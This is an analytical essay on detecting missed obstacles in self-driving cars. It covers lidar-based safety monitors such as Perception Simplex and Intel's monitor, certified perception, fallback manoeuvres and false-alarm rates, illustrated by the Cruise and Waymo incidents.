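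Tesla's position may also have been less absolute in private. Electrek (2025) writes that Tesla engineers reportedly tried to persuade Musk to keep radar. According to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), Musk later conceded in private messages that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but maintained that no good enough radar existed. Both accounts are second-hand. If they are right, the dispute was partly about the quality of radar in 2021. Waymo's current cars use a much more capable imaging radar.

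*Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Musk said in October 2026 that pets limit Tesla's driverless taxis at night because they are hard to see in the dark. Lambert argues that lidar and radar would solve this. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in the dark, but it also has limits in detecting animals as small and low as a cat.

### Finding obstacles without recognising them

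A second sensor is most useful if its detector makes different mistakes from the main detector. In *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) propose a lidar detector that detects obstacles without recognising what they are. A car avoids a collision by staying out of the area that obstacles cover, whether they are cars, cyclists or fallen ladders. The software therefore needs only the distance to each obstacle, within a known margin of error, and a line on the road that the car can't cross without hitting the obstacle.

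This removes much of what makes perception difficult. An object's height matters only if the car could pass underneath. Placing an object too close only makes the car overcautious, so the strict limit applies only to placing it too far away. The software can also leave out an object that is completely hidden behind another, since the car would have to hit the nearer one first. The planning methods described earlier still have to account for the possibility that someone steps out from behind the nearer object.

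Bansal and colleagues used an existing algorithm called Depth Clustering. It contains no trained network, so an engineer can work out in advance what it will detect. Its core is a test that separates road from obstacles:

1. Arrange the lidar points in a grid with one row for each laser and one column for each horizontal direction.
2. Start at the bottom of a column. The algorithm assumes that the lowest point is on the road.
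3. Calculate the slope of the line from each point to the next one up, α = arctan(height difference / horizontal difference). On a flat road α is close to 0°, and on the back of a truck it is close to 90°.
4. If α changes by more than 10° from one pair of points to the next, count the upper point as an obstacle, along with everything above it in that column.

Suppose a lidar is mounted 2.18 metres above the road, about the height in Waymo's public recordings, and a concrete block half a metre tall stands 26 metres away. A beam tilted down by 5° hits the road at 25 metres, just before the block. The next beam, at 4.5°, hits the block 14 centimetres above the road. The slope between these two points is only 7.6°, so the test classifies the second point as road. A third beam, at 4°, hits the block 37 centimetres up, directly above the second point. The slope between those two points is 90°,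 so the algorithm detects the block.

The algorithm is guaranteed to detect an upright obstacle that two neighbouring beams hit. The slope climbs from 0° to 90° in two steps, so at least one step is 45° or more, far above the 10° threshold. If only one beam hits the obstacle, the algorithm detects it only when that single slope exceeds 10°. The beam at 4° would pass over a block 20 centimetres tall, and the algorithm would miss it.

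Bansal and colleagues extended this proof to sloping surfaces and roads, measurement noise, and objects with a gap underneath, such as cars. For the main lidar in Waymo's recordings, which has 64 lasers and a range of 75 metres, the minimum height for guaranteed detection stayed below half a metre at every distance in the three cases they plotted. An obstacle must also be wide enough for a beam to hit it, about 17 centimetres at full range.

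The proof assumes that every beam that hits something solid returns an echo strong enough for the lidar to record. For bad weather, Bansal and colleagues use a rule of thumb that cuts the range to a tenth in haze and a hundredth in dense fog, which would reduce 75 metres to 75 centimetres. The rule is probably much too pessimistic, because it assumes that only the air weakens an echo, when distance also weakens it, even on a clear day. Underestimating the range is safer than overestimating it, but a car that followed this rule couldn't drive in fog at all.

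### Perception Simplex

*Perception Simplex* connects this detector to the brakes. It takes its name from an older control engineering design in which a simple, dependable controller takes over when a complex one becomes dangerous. Here the complex part is Apollo 5.0, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, and the simple part is a safety layer built on Depth Clustering.

Each time either system updates its detections, the safety layer checks whether Apollo's object list covers each obstacle the lidar algorithm has found. It leaves covered obstacles to Apollo. For each of the others, it calculates everywhere the obstacle could move in the time the car needs to stop. If that region overlaps the car's planned path, the safety layer overrides Apollo and brakes.

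This is the "any" rule without most of its false alarms. A lamp post that Apollo has ignored doesn't trigger braking, because it is not in the vehicle's path.

The braking comes in time only if the car is slow enough to stop within the distance at which detection is guaranteed. Let D be that distance minus a small safety margin, a the braking and L the delay before the brakes act. The car travels vL during the delay and v²/2a while braking, so D = vL + v²/2a. Solving for the speed gives

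v(max) = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

In the simulation, a was 7.5 metres per second squared and L was 0.01 seconds, which gave a limit of 17.71 metres per second (64 km/h). At that speed, D, the distance within which detection is guaranteed, is about 21 metres, although the simulated lidar had a range of 100 metres. The lidar had half as many lasers as Waymo's, spread over a wider angle, so the gaps between its beams were larger. If detection were guaranteed out to 75 metres, the same formula would allow about 75 mph, roughly the speed of the Ford in San Antonio.

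The delay of 0.01 seconds is optimistic, because the safety layer took up to 0.048 seconds in the paper's measurements to detect an obstacle and decide what to do, and real brakes take time to build up force. A total delay of 0.3 seconds would lower the limit from 17.71 to about 15.7 metres per second. The limit would be lower still on a wet road, where the car would brake less hard.

### How well it worked

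Bansal and colleagues first tested the lidar algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's recordings. The scenes contained 7,565 labelled objects that posed a risk of collision and were not too close for the method. An automatic comparison matched 7,402 of them and left 163 possible misses. The researchers inspected these by hand and concluded that none was a real miss. In 153 cases, they judged that the label was larger than the real object or out of place. The other ten cases all involved the same vehicle, which the algorithm had split into two boxes.

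This is a good result, but "no misses" depends on the researchers' judgement of the 163 cases. Many of the 7,565 are the same few objects in successive frames, so they amount to far fewer independent tests. The scenes had no fog or rain, and the test did not count false alarms.

The simulation placed a stationary car in the lane and started the automated car at speeds from 5 to 40 metres per second and distances from 10 to 100 metres. Bansal and colleagues deleted the stationary car from Apollo's detections to imitate a miss. In runs that began below the speed limit, the safety layer had the same outcomes as full braking from the start, including crashes when the car began too close to stop. Above the limit, the safety layer had more collisions than immediate full braking, as the formula predicts, although some runs still ended in a safe stop.

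Another test used a car parked in the next lane to check whether the safety layer interferes when nothing is wrong. With the safety layer, the vehicle braked slightly more than with Apollo alone because of brief false detections, but its speed hardly changed. The test covered only one manoeuvre, starting at walking pace, so it is weak evidence about a day of driving in traffic.

The guarantee covers only obstacles that stand still or move away, and only the test that separates road from obstacles. It doesn't extend to the later steps that group points and filter out noise, where a filter that removes false detections could also remove a real one.

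The safety layer also steps in only when an object is missing from the main system's list. In Tempe, Uber's software had the pedestrian on its list but usually predicted her path wrongly. A safety layer of this design would probably have treated her as detected and left the braking to Uber's system. Bansal and colleagues accept this limit. They give the example of a deer that the main system has detected. Hitting the deer may be better than swerving into other traffic, and the safety layer cannot judge that.

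### Intel's hierarchical monitor

A rule based on geometry tends to react to kerbs, bushes and bumps in the road. The Intel study *Safe Perception* (Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues, 2022) uses trained networks to sort out such doubtful cases, but does not let the networks override the geometry. The study aimed to miss under 0.2% of relevant objects with under 2% false alarms.

The monitor gives every lidar point three scores from 0 to 1. The first comes from a geometric rule and is high if the point is well above the road and too low for the car to pass underneath. The second comes from a network trained on lidar data, and the third from a network that labels each pixel of the camera image as car, road, sky and so on. If the geometric score is above 0.9, the monitor keeps the point regardless of the other two scores. If the geometric score is between 0.5 and 0.9, the monitor keeps the point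 only if the other two scores give enough support. It discards all other points.

A mistake by either network therefore cannot remove a point that is clearly part of an obstacle. The monitor converts the remaining points into an occupancy grid, compares the grid with the main detector's object list, and adds whatever the list is missing.

Buerkle and colleagues tested it on public recordings from Lyft, with PointPillars, a widely used lidar detector, as the main system. They counted 3,046 objects on the road within 36 metres ahead and 8.5 metres to the side.

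| | Objects missed | False reports |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric rule alone, most sensitive setting | 4 | 539 |
| Geometric rule alone, normal setting | 15 | 41 |
| Full monitor | 4 | 59 |
| PointPillars, confidence threshold 0.5 | 90 | 9 |
| PointPillars, confidence threshold 0.2 | 20 | 115 |
| PointPillars (0.5) with the monitor | 4 | 62 |

The combination missed four objects, or 0.13%, which was within the target. All four were largely hidden, and the monitor had detected another car in between. Lowering the threshold of PointPillars is simpler, but it left five times as many misses as the combination and nearly twice as many false reports. At a threshold of 0.3, PointPillars failed to report a cyclist in plain view. In another scene, raising the threshold by 0.1 made it miss a truck directly ahead.

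The "under 2%" figure for false alarms is the share of the monitor's reports that were false: 59 of 3,101, or 1.9%. It is not a share of frames, and it can't be converted into false alarms per hour without knowing how much driving the frames represent. Causes of the false alarms included overhanging branches, plants at the edge of the road and spray behind another car.

The recordings were also easier for the trained parts than new roads would be. Buerkle and colleagues held back about 5% of each scene's frames for testing, so PointPillars and the lidar network had probably learned from nearly identical frames of the same scenes. The geometric rule learns nothing from data and did not have this advantage. The results also provide little evidence about highways, because a car braking at 7.5 metres per second squared can stop within the 36-metre zone only from about 84 km/h or less.

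PointPillars and the monitor's main rule both depend on lidar, so fog or a failed laser can make them fail at the same time. For this reason, Buerkle and colleagues recommend adding other kinds of sensor to a finished vehicle.

### Making the driving system prove that the road is empty

Perception Simplex and Intel's monitor both search for obstacles that the main system has missed. Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues, in *Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars*, instead require the driving system to prove its view of the scene before it may act on it. The system has to submit a certificate, which is a set of lidar points sorted into objects and road, with a velocity for each object. A small, separate monitor then checks five things:

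- The points of each object are close enough together to belong to one thing.
- They move at compatible velocities.
- Every cell of a grid covering the view ahead contains at least one point.
- Every point labelled as road is at road height.
- No object is within the distance the car needs to stop, given both velocities.

The third check bears most directly on missing detections. To show that a lane is clear, a driving system has to present points from the road surface, and it must account even for open sky, with points at infinite distance. Guajardo and colleagues describe this as relying on "the presence, and never the absence" of readings. The certificate fails if an object list is empty because the sensor recorded nothing.

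The fifth check applies to every object, including those the main system has detected but misjudged. One simulated scenario imitated the Tempe crash, with a bicycle crossing ahead of the car. The driving system had correctly separated the bicycle from the rest of the scene, but the monitor flagged the bicycle as too close for the car's speed and would have ordered emergency braking. Perception Simplex lacks such a check.

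The method is at an early stage. Guajardo and colleagues describe four kinds of simulated scenario and report no error rates. Their checks don't yet allow for noise or for points that the lidar fails to record. On a real road some points are always missing, so a wet patch of asphalt could fail the third check even when the street is empty. A surface seen at a shallow angle can also fail, because neighbouring points on it may be far apart. The certificate also needs a velocity for each point, which most lidars in use do not measure.

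### Low, thin and dark objects

All three methods rely mainly on lidar points, and some real objects, such as low ones lying on the road, return few or none. With beams half a degree apart, as in the concrete-block example, the slope test is certain to find the 20-centimetre block only within about 14 metres. A car braking at 7.5 metres per second squared can stop in that distance from about 50 km/h. A cat is not much taller than the block, so a lidar of this kind would not fully solve Musk's problem with pets. More closely spaced beams would increase the detection distance.

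The lidar can miss a thin object that stands between two beams. At 75 metres, the algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle only if it is at least about 17 centimetres wide, which excludes many signposts. At 20 metres, five centimetres is enough. A surface that rises at less than 10° counts as road at any distance, so the algorithm would treat a sheet of metal lying almost flat as road. It can also miss obstacles very close to the car, because it needs a point on the road in front of them, and the main lidar in Waymo's recordings first reaches the road at 6.7 metres. Waymo's cars have extra lidars lower down that can cover this area.

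Dark paint can absorb the laser, glass can let it through and mirrors can deflect it, so the assumption that every beam returns doesn't always hold. If a black car returned no points, it would leave a hole in the data, where the slope test would find no obstacle. Certified perception would reject that hole, but it would also reject many harmless ones. Radar is the better second sensor for such a car because its echo depends on the metal, not the colour of the paint. Neither Perception Simplex nor Intel's monitor uses radar, and Bansal and colleagues list as future work a detector that combines several kinds of sensor and offers the same sort of guarantee.

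## What the vehicle does after a warning

Perception Simplex can brake for a missed obstacle because its lidar algorithm has located it. Many warnings are vaguer. A sensor may have lost half its range in fog, or a monitor may report that the detector has missed something somewhere in the image. Braking hard for every such warning would endanger the traffic behind, so a vehicle also needs milder responses. One is a degraded mode, in which the vehicle keeps driving under restrictions such as a lower speed. If it can't continue safely in that mode, it moves to a minimal risk condition, a stable state in which it has usually stopped.

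Getting to that state can be dangerous too. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian and stopped. It then set off again to find a better place to stop, dragging her along the road.

### From extra caution to a full stop

The table lists the main responses, from mildest to most severe. Each relies on equipment or people that may also be unavailable when the warning comes.

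| Response | What still has to work |
|---|---|
| Raise caution, for example by not overtaking | Perception, apart from the suspected gap |
| Slow down | The brakes, and an estimate of how far the sensors can see |
| Widen the gap to the car ahead | Detection of that car |
| Alert the driver | A driver who is awake and can see the road |
| Ask remote staff | A data link, usable camera images, free staff and a safe place to wait |
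| Pull over | Steering, a view to the side and behind, and an accurate map |
| Stop in the lane | The brakes, the hazard lights and the attention of drivers behind |

Pulling over requires more from the perception system than driving slowly in the same lane. A car with mud on its right-hand camera may need that camera to find a space at the kerb. Stopping in the lane requires little more than brakes, but the car then depends on the drivers behind to avoid hitting it.

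In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Cruise (2024) describes five degraded states. A higher number means that the car can do less:

- **State 1:** The car has a harmless fault and finishes its shift.
- **State 2:** It finishes its trip, under stricter limits if needed, and returns to the depot.
- **State 3:** It pulls over at the side of the road, parks and turns on its hazard lights.
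- **State 4:** It has lost part of its main driving system. A backup slows it gradually and steers it out of places such as intersections.
- **State 5:** It has lost the main driving system completely and stops quickly in its lane.

These states are for malfunctions, so a working camera facing the sun would not trigger any of them. A car needs a separate check that detects glare or fog and can also restrict how the car drives.

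### How fast the car can go when it sees less

A car that can see only a distance R ahead should be able to stop within R. The speed limit from Perception Simplex works here too, with R in place of the distance at which detection is guaranteed. For braking a and a delay t before the brakes act, the limit is

v = −at + √(a²t² + 2aR)

If the car starts braking after half a second, slows at 7 metres per second squared, and can see 60 metres ahead, its highest safe speed is about 25.7 metres per second, or 57 mph.

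| Visible range | Hard braking after 0.5 s | Comfortable braking (2 m/s²) after 0.5 s | Hard braking after 2.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 39 mph | 22 mph | 21 mph |
| 60 m | 57 mph | 32 mph | 37 mph |
| 100 m | 76 mph | 43 mph | 53 mph |

The last column better approximates a human driver responding to a surprise. With 60 metres of visibility, relying on the driver instead of automatic braking lowers the safe speed by about 20 mph.

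R has to be the distance at which the car would detect the hardest-to-detect object it might meet, such as a pedestrian in dark clothes. The formula also assumes the obstacle is standing still. If a car may be coming the other way in the same lane, each car has to stop within about half the visible range, so 60 metres of visibility allows only 39 mph.

The car also needs time to slow down. Suppose it is travelling at 70 mph when fog cuts its sensing range to 60 metres. Slowing comfortably to a safe 57 mph takes 2.8 seconds and about 80 metres, which is farther than the car could see when it began to slow. If a stopped car came into view at that moment, the moving car would hit it at about 42 mph even with hard braking. A car that can see a fog bank ahead should therefore slow down before entering it.

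A wider gap to the car in front helps in the same way. At 57 mph, a two-second gap is 51 metres. If the car ahead swerves around an obstacle at the last moment, the obstacle may come into view too late for the following car to stop. A three-second gap would leave 77 metres.

### Asking the driver to take over

A driver who gets an alert has to notice the hazard, identify it, decide what to do and act. Exponent, an engineering firm that analysed the October 2023 crash for Cruise, summarises research on how long this takes. Attentive drivers respond to expected hazards in 1.1 to 1.6 seconds on average, and to unexpected hazards at night in about 2 to 3 seconds.

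These figures are for people who were already driving. Someone whose car has been steering itself may also have to look up, work out what the traffic is doing and put their hands back on the wheel, so the figures are better treated as a minimum for a takeover than as an estimate. In some of the Tesla crashes described earlier, the alert came immediately before impact, which would be too late even for an attentive driver.

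At 57 mph, a car travels 51 to 77 metres in 2 to 3 seconds. With 60 metres of visibility, a driver who takes 3 seconds to react would hit a stopped car before starting to brake.

Slowing the vehicle while alerting the driver can prevent a collision. Suppose a stopped car is 100 metres ahead, and the driver takes three seconds to respond to the alert and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. If the vehicle holds 57 mph until the driver responds, it hits the stopped car at about 41 mph. If it brakes gently during those three seconds, at 2 metres per second squared, the driver can stop with about four metres to spare. Gentle braking is also easy to cancel if the alert is false.

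### Does the missed object matter?

Some missed detections do not affect safety. For example, a vehicle driving straight on does not need to respond if its detector misses a car parked on a side street. *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty, Feng et al., 2024) describes a network called SPARQ, trained to identify the misses that do affect safety and to suggest a safer plan.

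SPARQ relies on a separate monitor to estimate the position and speed of whatever the detector has missed. It combines these estimates with a map, the recent movements of nearby traffic and the vehicle's planned path, then rates the plan as safe, risky or safety-critical. If the plan is unsafe, SPARQ rates a batch of alternatives and the vehicle can switch to a better one. SPARQ takes 0.024 seconds to rate about 256 plans, and a car at 57 mph travels 0.6 metres in that time.

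Chakraborty and colleagues made the training examples from recordings of traffic in Las Vegas. They usually removed a road user from a scene, ran a planner on the altered scene, and then scored the resulting paths with the road user put back. The scoring ranks avoiding a collision above staying on the road, and both above obeying traffic lights and speed limits.

In tests, SPARQ had a false-positive rate of 8.1% (acceptable plans flagged as unsafe) and a false-negative rate of 8.5% (unsafe plans accepted). For safety-critical plans, SPARQ can be compared with a more cautious method that rejects any plan crossing an area the missed road user could reach.

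| | Critical plans caught, out of 100 | Other plans wrongly flagged as critical |
|---|---|---|
| SPARQ | 92 | about 36 |
| Reachable-area method | 99 | about 231 |

The cautious method misses fewer dangerous plans, but it can reject every alternative and leave stopping as the only option. SPARQ keeps the car moving more often, but it passes about one critical plan in twelve. Some of the plans it wrongly flagged may still have been risky, so some of those warnings may have been useful.

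The tests gave SPARQ the exact state of the missed road user, which a real monitor could only estimate, and included no false reports from the monitor. In one published example, SPARQ proposed driving off the road to get around a missed car because there was a kerb on one side and another vehicle on the other. That may be the best choice if the car is there, but if the monitor is wrong, the vehicle leaves the road unnecessarily. Several of the learned monitors described earlier could not work with SPARQ because their alarms give no position.

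*Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*, by Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević, describes a monitor that makes its own estimate of the free space ahead and checks that the planned path stays inside it. If the path does not, the monitor stops it from reaching the steering and brakes, and a backup system takes over. If a monitor error causes the backup to brake suddenly, the car behind could run into the vehicle.

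Their solution is to share the monitor's estimate with the planner before it chooses a path. The planner then uses only space that is free in both its own estimate and the monitor's. If the monitor alone has detected a stopped car, the planner can steer or slow for it early enough to avoid an emergency. The route may be less comfortable, and the proof assumes that the planner's perception and the monitor do not fail together, so it does not cover fog that blinds both.

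### The Cruise crash

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with nobody on board was waiting at a red light in San Francisco, next to a Nissan. When the light turned green, both cars drove towards the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection. A pedestrian entered the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal, crossed the Cruise car's lane and paused in front of the Nissan because of oncoming traffic. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking, throwing her into the path of the Cruise car, and then fled.

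The table combines Exponent's timeline with details from *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), an analysis by a specialist in self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph; the Cruise car is travelling at 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 | The Cruise car's software drops the pedestrian's track, then detects her only intermittently |
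| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 metres from the point of impact |
| −0.3 | The software classifies her correctly for the last time |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking because something is occupying the road |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
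| 3.8 | A wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| 5.8 | The car enters a degraded state and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest, about 20 feet (6 metres) farther on |

Exponent concludes that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the first impact, and that the Cruise car might not have avoided it even if it had reacted when the Nissan hit the pedestrian. The second conclusion is hard to reconcile with Exponent's calculation that a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented contact. The Nissan had hit the pedestrian 2.1 seconds before that, in view of the Cruise car's cameras.

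The software had also predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision between them, but it checked those paths only for conflicts with the car's own route. Koopman describes the car's behaviour as consistent with "forgetting" a pedestrian who had just been hit a few feet away. Her track ended where a real person could not have left the scene, which is the kind of disappearance the consistency checks described earlier test for.

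### Why the car moved again

Cruise's software based its response to a collision on the type of object hit, the side of the car that took the impact and the likely severity. After a frontal collision with a pedestrian, the car should have stayed where it was. The software needed the pedestrian's location, but it did not need to recognise her as a pedestrian because it treated every object other than a vehicle as one.

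To locate the impact, the software used the object's track from just before the collision. The pedestrian was lying so close to the front of the car that the lidar could detect only a raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore classified the collision as a side impact, which called for a less severe response, a stop in the outermost lane.

The car was already in that lane, so it could have stayed where it was. But the map had the wrong label for the edge of the lane, and the software determined that the car had to move. It waited about a twentieth of a second, then moved, reaching 7.7 mph.

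The pedestrian's feet and lower legs remained visible to a camera on the car's left side throughout. The software detected her legs briefly but never classified or tracked them. The car eventually stopped because its left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a fault. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. Her injuries were therefore limited by a check on whether the car could move accurately, which did not depend on detecting her.

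Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so a self-test before the pullover would have passed. In ISO 21448 terms, the problem was a functional insufficiency.

### The recall and the missing account

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) covers 950 driving systems. It says the error could recur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. Cruise updated the collision software and said the new version would have kept the car stationary in this crash. The filing does not explain what the update changed or how it would handle other collisions that the software misclassified.

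California's motor vehicle regulator, the DMV, suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. It accused Cruise of failing to disclose the second movement at a meeting the day after the crash. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that investigated for Cruise, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before that day's meetings with officials. Cruise's staff tried to play the full video but did not mention the dragging aloud, and connection problems probably prevented officials in three of the meetings from seeing the video clearly. The firm did not find that Cruise had intended to mislead officials.

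Koopman recommends reading both reports as the most favourable account Cruise could give, because Cruise commissioned them while trying to regain regulators' trust. Large parts of Exponent's analysis are also blacked out. Even so, Exponent writes that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

### Checking for hazards before a fallback manoeuvre

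The Cruise car's software treated pulling over as the cautious choice, so it did not require strong evidence that the way was clear. But pulling over has the same kinds of hazards as other manoeuvres, and the car may be doing it just after its perception has failed, so the manoeuvre needs its own safety check.

Koopman proposes that a car should not move after a collision until it has accounted for every vulnerable road user nearby, including anyone who might be underneath it. The Cruise car had enough information for this rule to keep it stopped, since it had tracked a pedestrian for more than half a minute, lost track of her beside another vehicle and then hit something. A planner could mark the space under and around the car as unknown until another sensor or a person had confirmed that it was clear.

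Remote staff could have made that check. They connected within five seconds of the impact, and according to notes from later interviews, one of them saw the pedestrian on the bonnet and heard the bumps. By then the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that a brief wait for remote staff after a collision is justified, even though the car blocks the lane. He also suggests that earlier criticism of Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have encouraged the company to make them move quickly.

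A wait like this differs from Uber's programmed one-second delay in Tempe, which postponed braking while the car was still approaching the pedestrian. The Cruise car had already stopped, on a street with a 25 mph limit. Waiting there carried some risk of a rear-end collision, but much less than on a freeway.

SAE defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that the remaining risk need not be minimal. One stopped position can be much more dangerous than another even if both meet the definition. The definition also leaves out the risk of reaching the stopped position, so it is not enough to decide what the vehicle should do after a warning.

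### Stopped in a freeway lane

Two fatal crashes in October 2025, described in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026), show how dangerous a stationary car on a freeway can be. In one, at about 9:25 p.m. on 6 October, a Tesla Model 3 had stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida. A truck clipped it and pushed it into a second truck, killing the driver.

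The other crash happened just after 3 a.m. on 31 October, on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona. A pickup ran into the back of a stopped Model 3 in clear weather, and the Tesla's driver died (Lambert, 2026, *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*). Only in August 2026 did Electrek match the two crashes to Tesla's reports to NHTSA. In both reports, Tesla gives the car's speed as 0 mph and its driver-assistance status as "Verified Engaged".

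Nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can tell from these reports why the cars stopped, because Tesla blacked out the crash descriptions and software versions. The system, the driver or a breakdown may have stopped the car. NHTSA's order covers any crash in which the system was engaged within 30 seconds of impact, so even a verified entry does not show that the system was responsible. The crashes are evidence that standing in a live lane is dangerous, but not that a perception warning caused the cars to stop there.

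A car that stops in its lane also becomes an obstacle that other driving systems handle badly. At 70 mph, for example, Ford's cruise control would not slow for a stopped car unless its sensors had earlier detected that car moving. Hazard lights may not help much, since the Honda in San Antonio probably had at least one flashing. On a fast road, slowing down and continuing to a shoulder or exit will often be safer than stopping, as long as the car's sensors can still detect obstacles far enough ahead for its speed.

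Rules for driver assistance could require manufacturers to show how their systems handle such cases. The Netherlands approved the supervised version of FSD in April 2026 under UN Regulation 171, but kept its safety review confidential at Tesla's request, according to Popa. Outsiders therefore can't check what the review concluded about unexpected stops.

### When the traffic lights went dark

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. A driverless car's map shows where to expect a signal. If the car's cameras detect no light there, either the signal has lost power or the cameras have missed it. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that this is the safe choice.

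The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But they sent so many confirmation requests at once that the staff could not keep up, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. The Voice of San Francisco reports that a Waymo director told city supervisors the cars had little trouble early in the power cut, but that the difficulties grew towards evening.

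A small shortage of staff is enough to cause this. Suppose remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute and 45 arrive. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and a new request takes almost four minutes to answer. Each car has a sensible reason to ask for help, but the power cut gives them all that reason at once. The result is a common-cause failure of the remote help the cars rely on.

Remote staff could not drive the cars away because they give advice but do not take control, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's emergency department made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and that one wait lasted 53 minutes. Waymo later told the state regulator that its stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according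 to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the failure was in operational management rather than in the cars' software.

Waymo paused its service that day and instructed the cars to pull over and park. It has since changed the system so it can alert the whole fleet to a regional power cut. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), cars that receive the alert no longer need to send a request at dark signals.

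This is a sensible use of prior information, because a signal that appears dark during a power cut probably is dark. But the message could mislead a car at a junction that still has power. If glare hid a red light there, the car might treat the junction as a four-way stop and cross while the cross traffic had a green light. A map of the affected streets would reduce this risk if Waymo kept it up to date.

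A stationary car still needs power, and on July 4, 2026, Waymo cars idling in San Francisco's holiday traffic ran out of battery and blocked the road for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). The city's mayor then asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*). Later that month, a federal lawmaker proposed standards to keep robotaxis from blocking first responders (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*).

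Regulators have also acted against cars that kept going when they should have stopped. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state barred Waymo from its freeways starting 11 November 2026. The DMV cited repeated entries into active construction zones, including one by three cars on Highway 101, and an incident involving highway patrol vehicles. Waymo said nobody was hurt in the Highway 101 incident. It also temporarily restricted its freeway service in other markets.

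## False warnings and the testing of monitors

A false warning can make a car slow down, pull over or ask remote staff for help unnecessarily, so a monitor's warnings must be right often enough to justify acting on them. Accuracy on single frames is a poor guide to this, because a car checks so many frames that even a low error rate can produce frequent false warnings.

### From 2% to 720 an hour

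Suppose a monitor checks the object list ten times a second and wrongly raises a flag in 2% of checks. It makes 36,000 checks an hour, so it raises 720 false flags an hour, or one every five seconds. If the detector makes a dangerous miss once in 1,000 hours of driving, the monitor will raise 720,000 false flags for each dangerous miss, even if it catches every miss.

A false-alarm rate of 2% is not unusually high. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated a lidar monitor that also ran at ten time steps a second and raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of them, or about 140 to 360 an hour.

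The monitor could raise an alarm only after five flags in a row. If its errors are independent, the chance of five false flags in a row is 0.02⁵, or about 3 in a billion, which gives roughly one false alarm in a year of nonstop driving. The five checks take about half a second, and a car at 72 mph covers 16 metres in that time. If the monitor flags a real miss in only 80% of checks, getting five flags in a row takes about a second on average, and the car covers 33 metres.

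The calculation fails when errors cluster, as they usually do. A shadow that looks like an obstacle in one frame will probably look like one in the next. Suppose the monitor still raises 720 false flags an hour, but each one makes the next 90% likely. The flags then come in about 72 runs an hour, and two-thirds of the runs reach five flags, which produces 47 false alarms an hour instead of one a year. Reducing that to one an hour would require 42 flags in a row. That takes more than four seconds, during which a car at 72 mph travels 135 metres.

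A developer can't determine from a published per-frame false-alarm rate how often the car will brake unnecessarily. To find out, the developer has to run the monitor on long, continuous drives and count separate alarms per hour.

### Choosing when to act

Let p be the chance that a car is in the lane, given all the evidence so far. Let B be the harm that a response avoids if the car is there, and F the harm that the response causes if the lane is empty. The response is worth making when pB is greater than (1 − p)F, which means when

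p > F / (F + B)

The table applies this to two responses, using illustrative values on a scale where hitting a stopped car at highway speed is 100.

| | Harm avoided if a car is there (B) | Harm caused if the lane is empty (F) | Better than driving on if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow gently | 40 | 0.05 | 0.12% |
| Brake hard | 90 | 5 | 5.3% |

If the car could only brake hard, it would do nothing until p reached 5.3%. If it can also slow gently, it can start to respond at 0.12%. The gentler option also raises the threshold for hard braking to about 9%, because braking hard avoids only 50 more units of harm than slowing gently and adds 4.95 units of false-alarm penalty.

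In the earlier example of an empty object list, the car should therefore keep driving on an ordinary stretch of road, even in glare. It should slow gently after a swerve in clear view (p = 0.25%) and brake hard after a swerve in glare (p = 15%).

The harm from each kind of error also changes from moment to moment. If the rear sensors detect nobody behind, F for hard braking might fall from 5 to 0.5, and the threshold against driving on would drop from 5.3% to about 0.6%. A fixed threshold has to suit both an empty road and one with a truck close behind.

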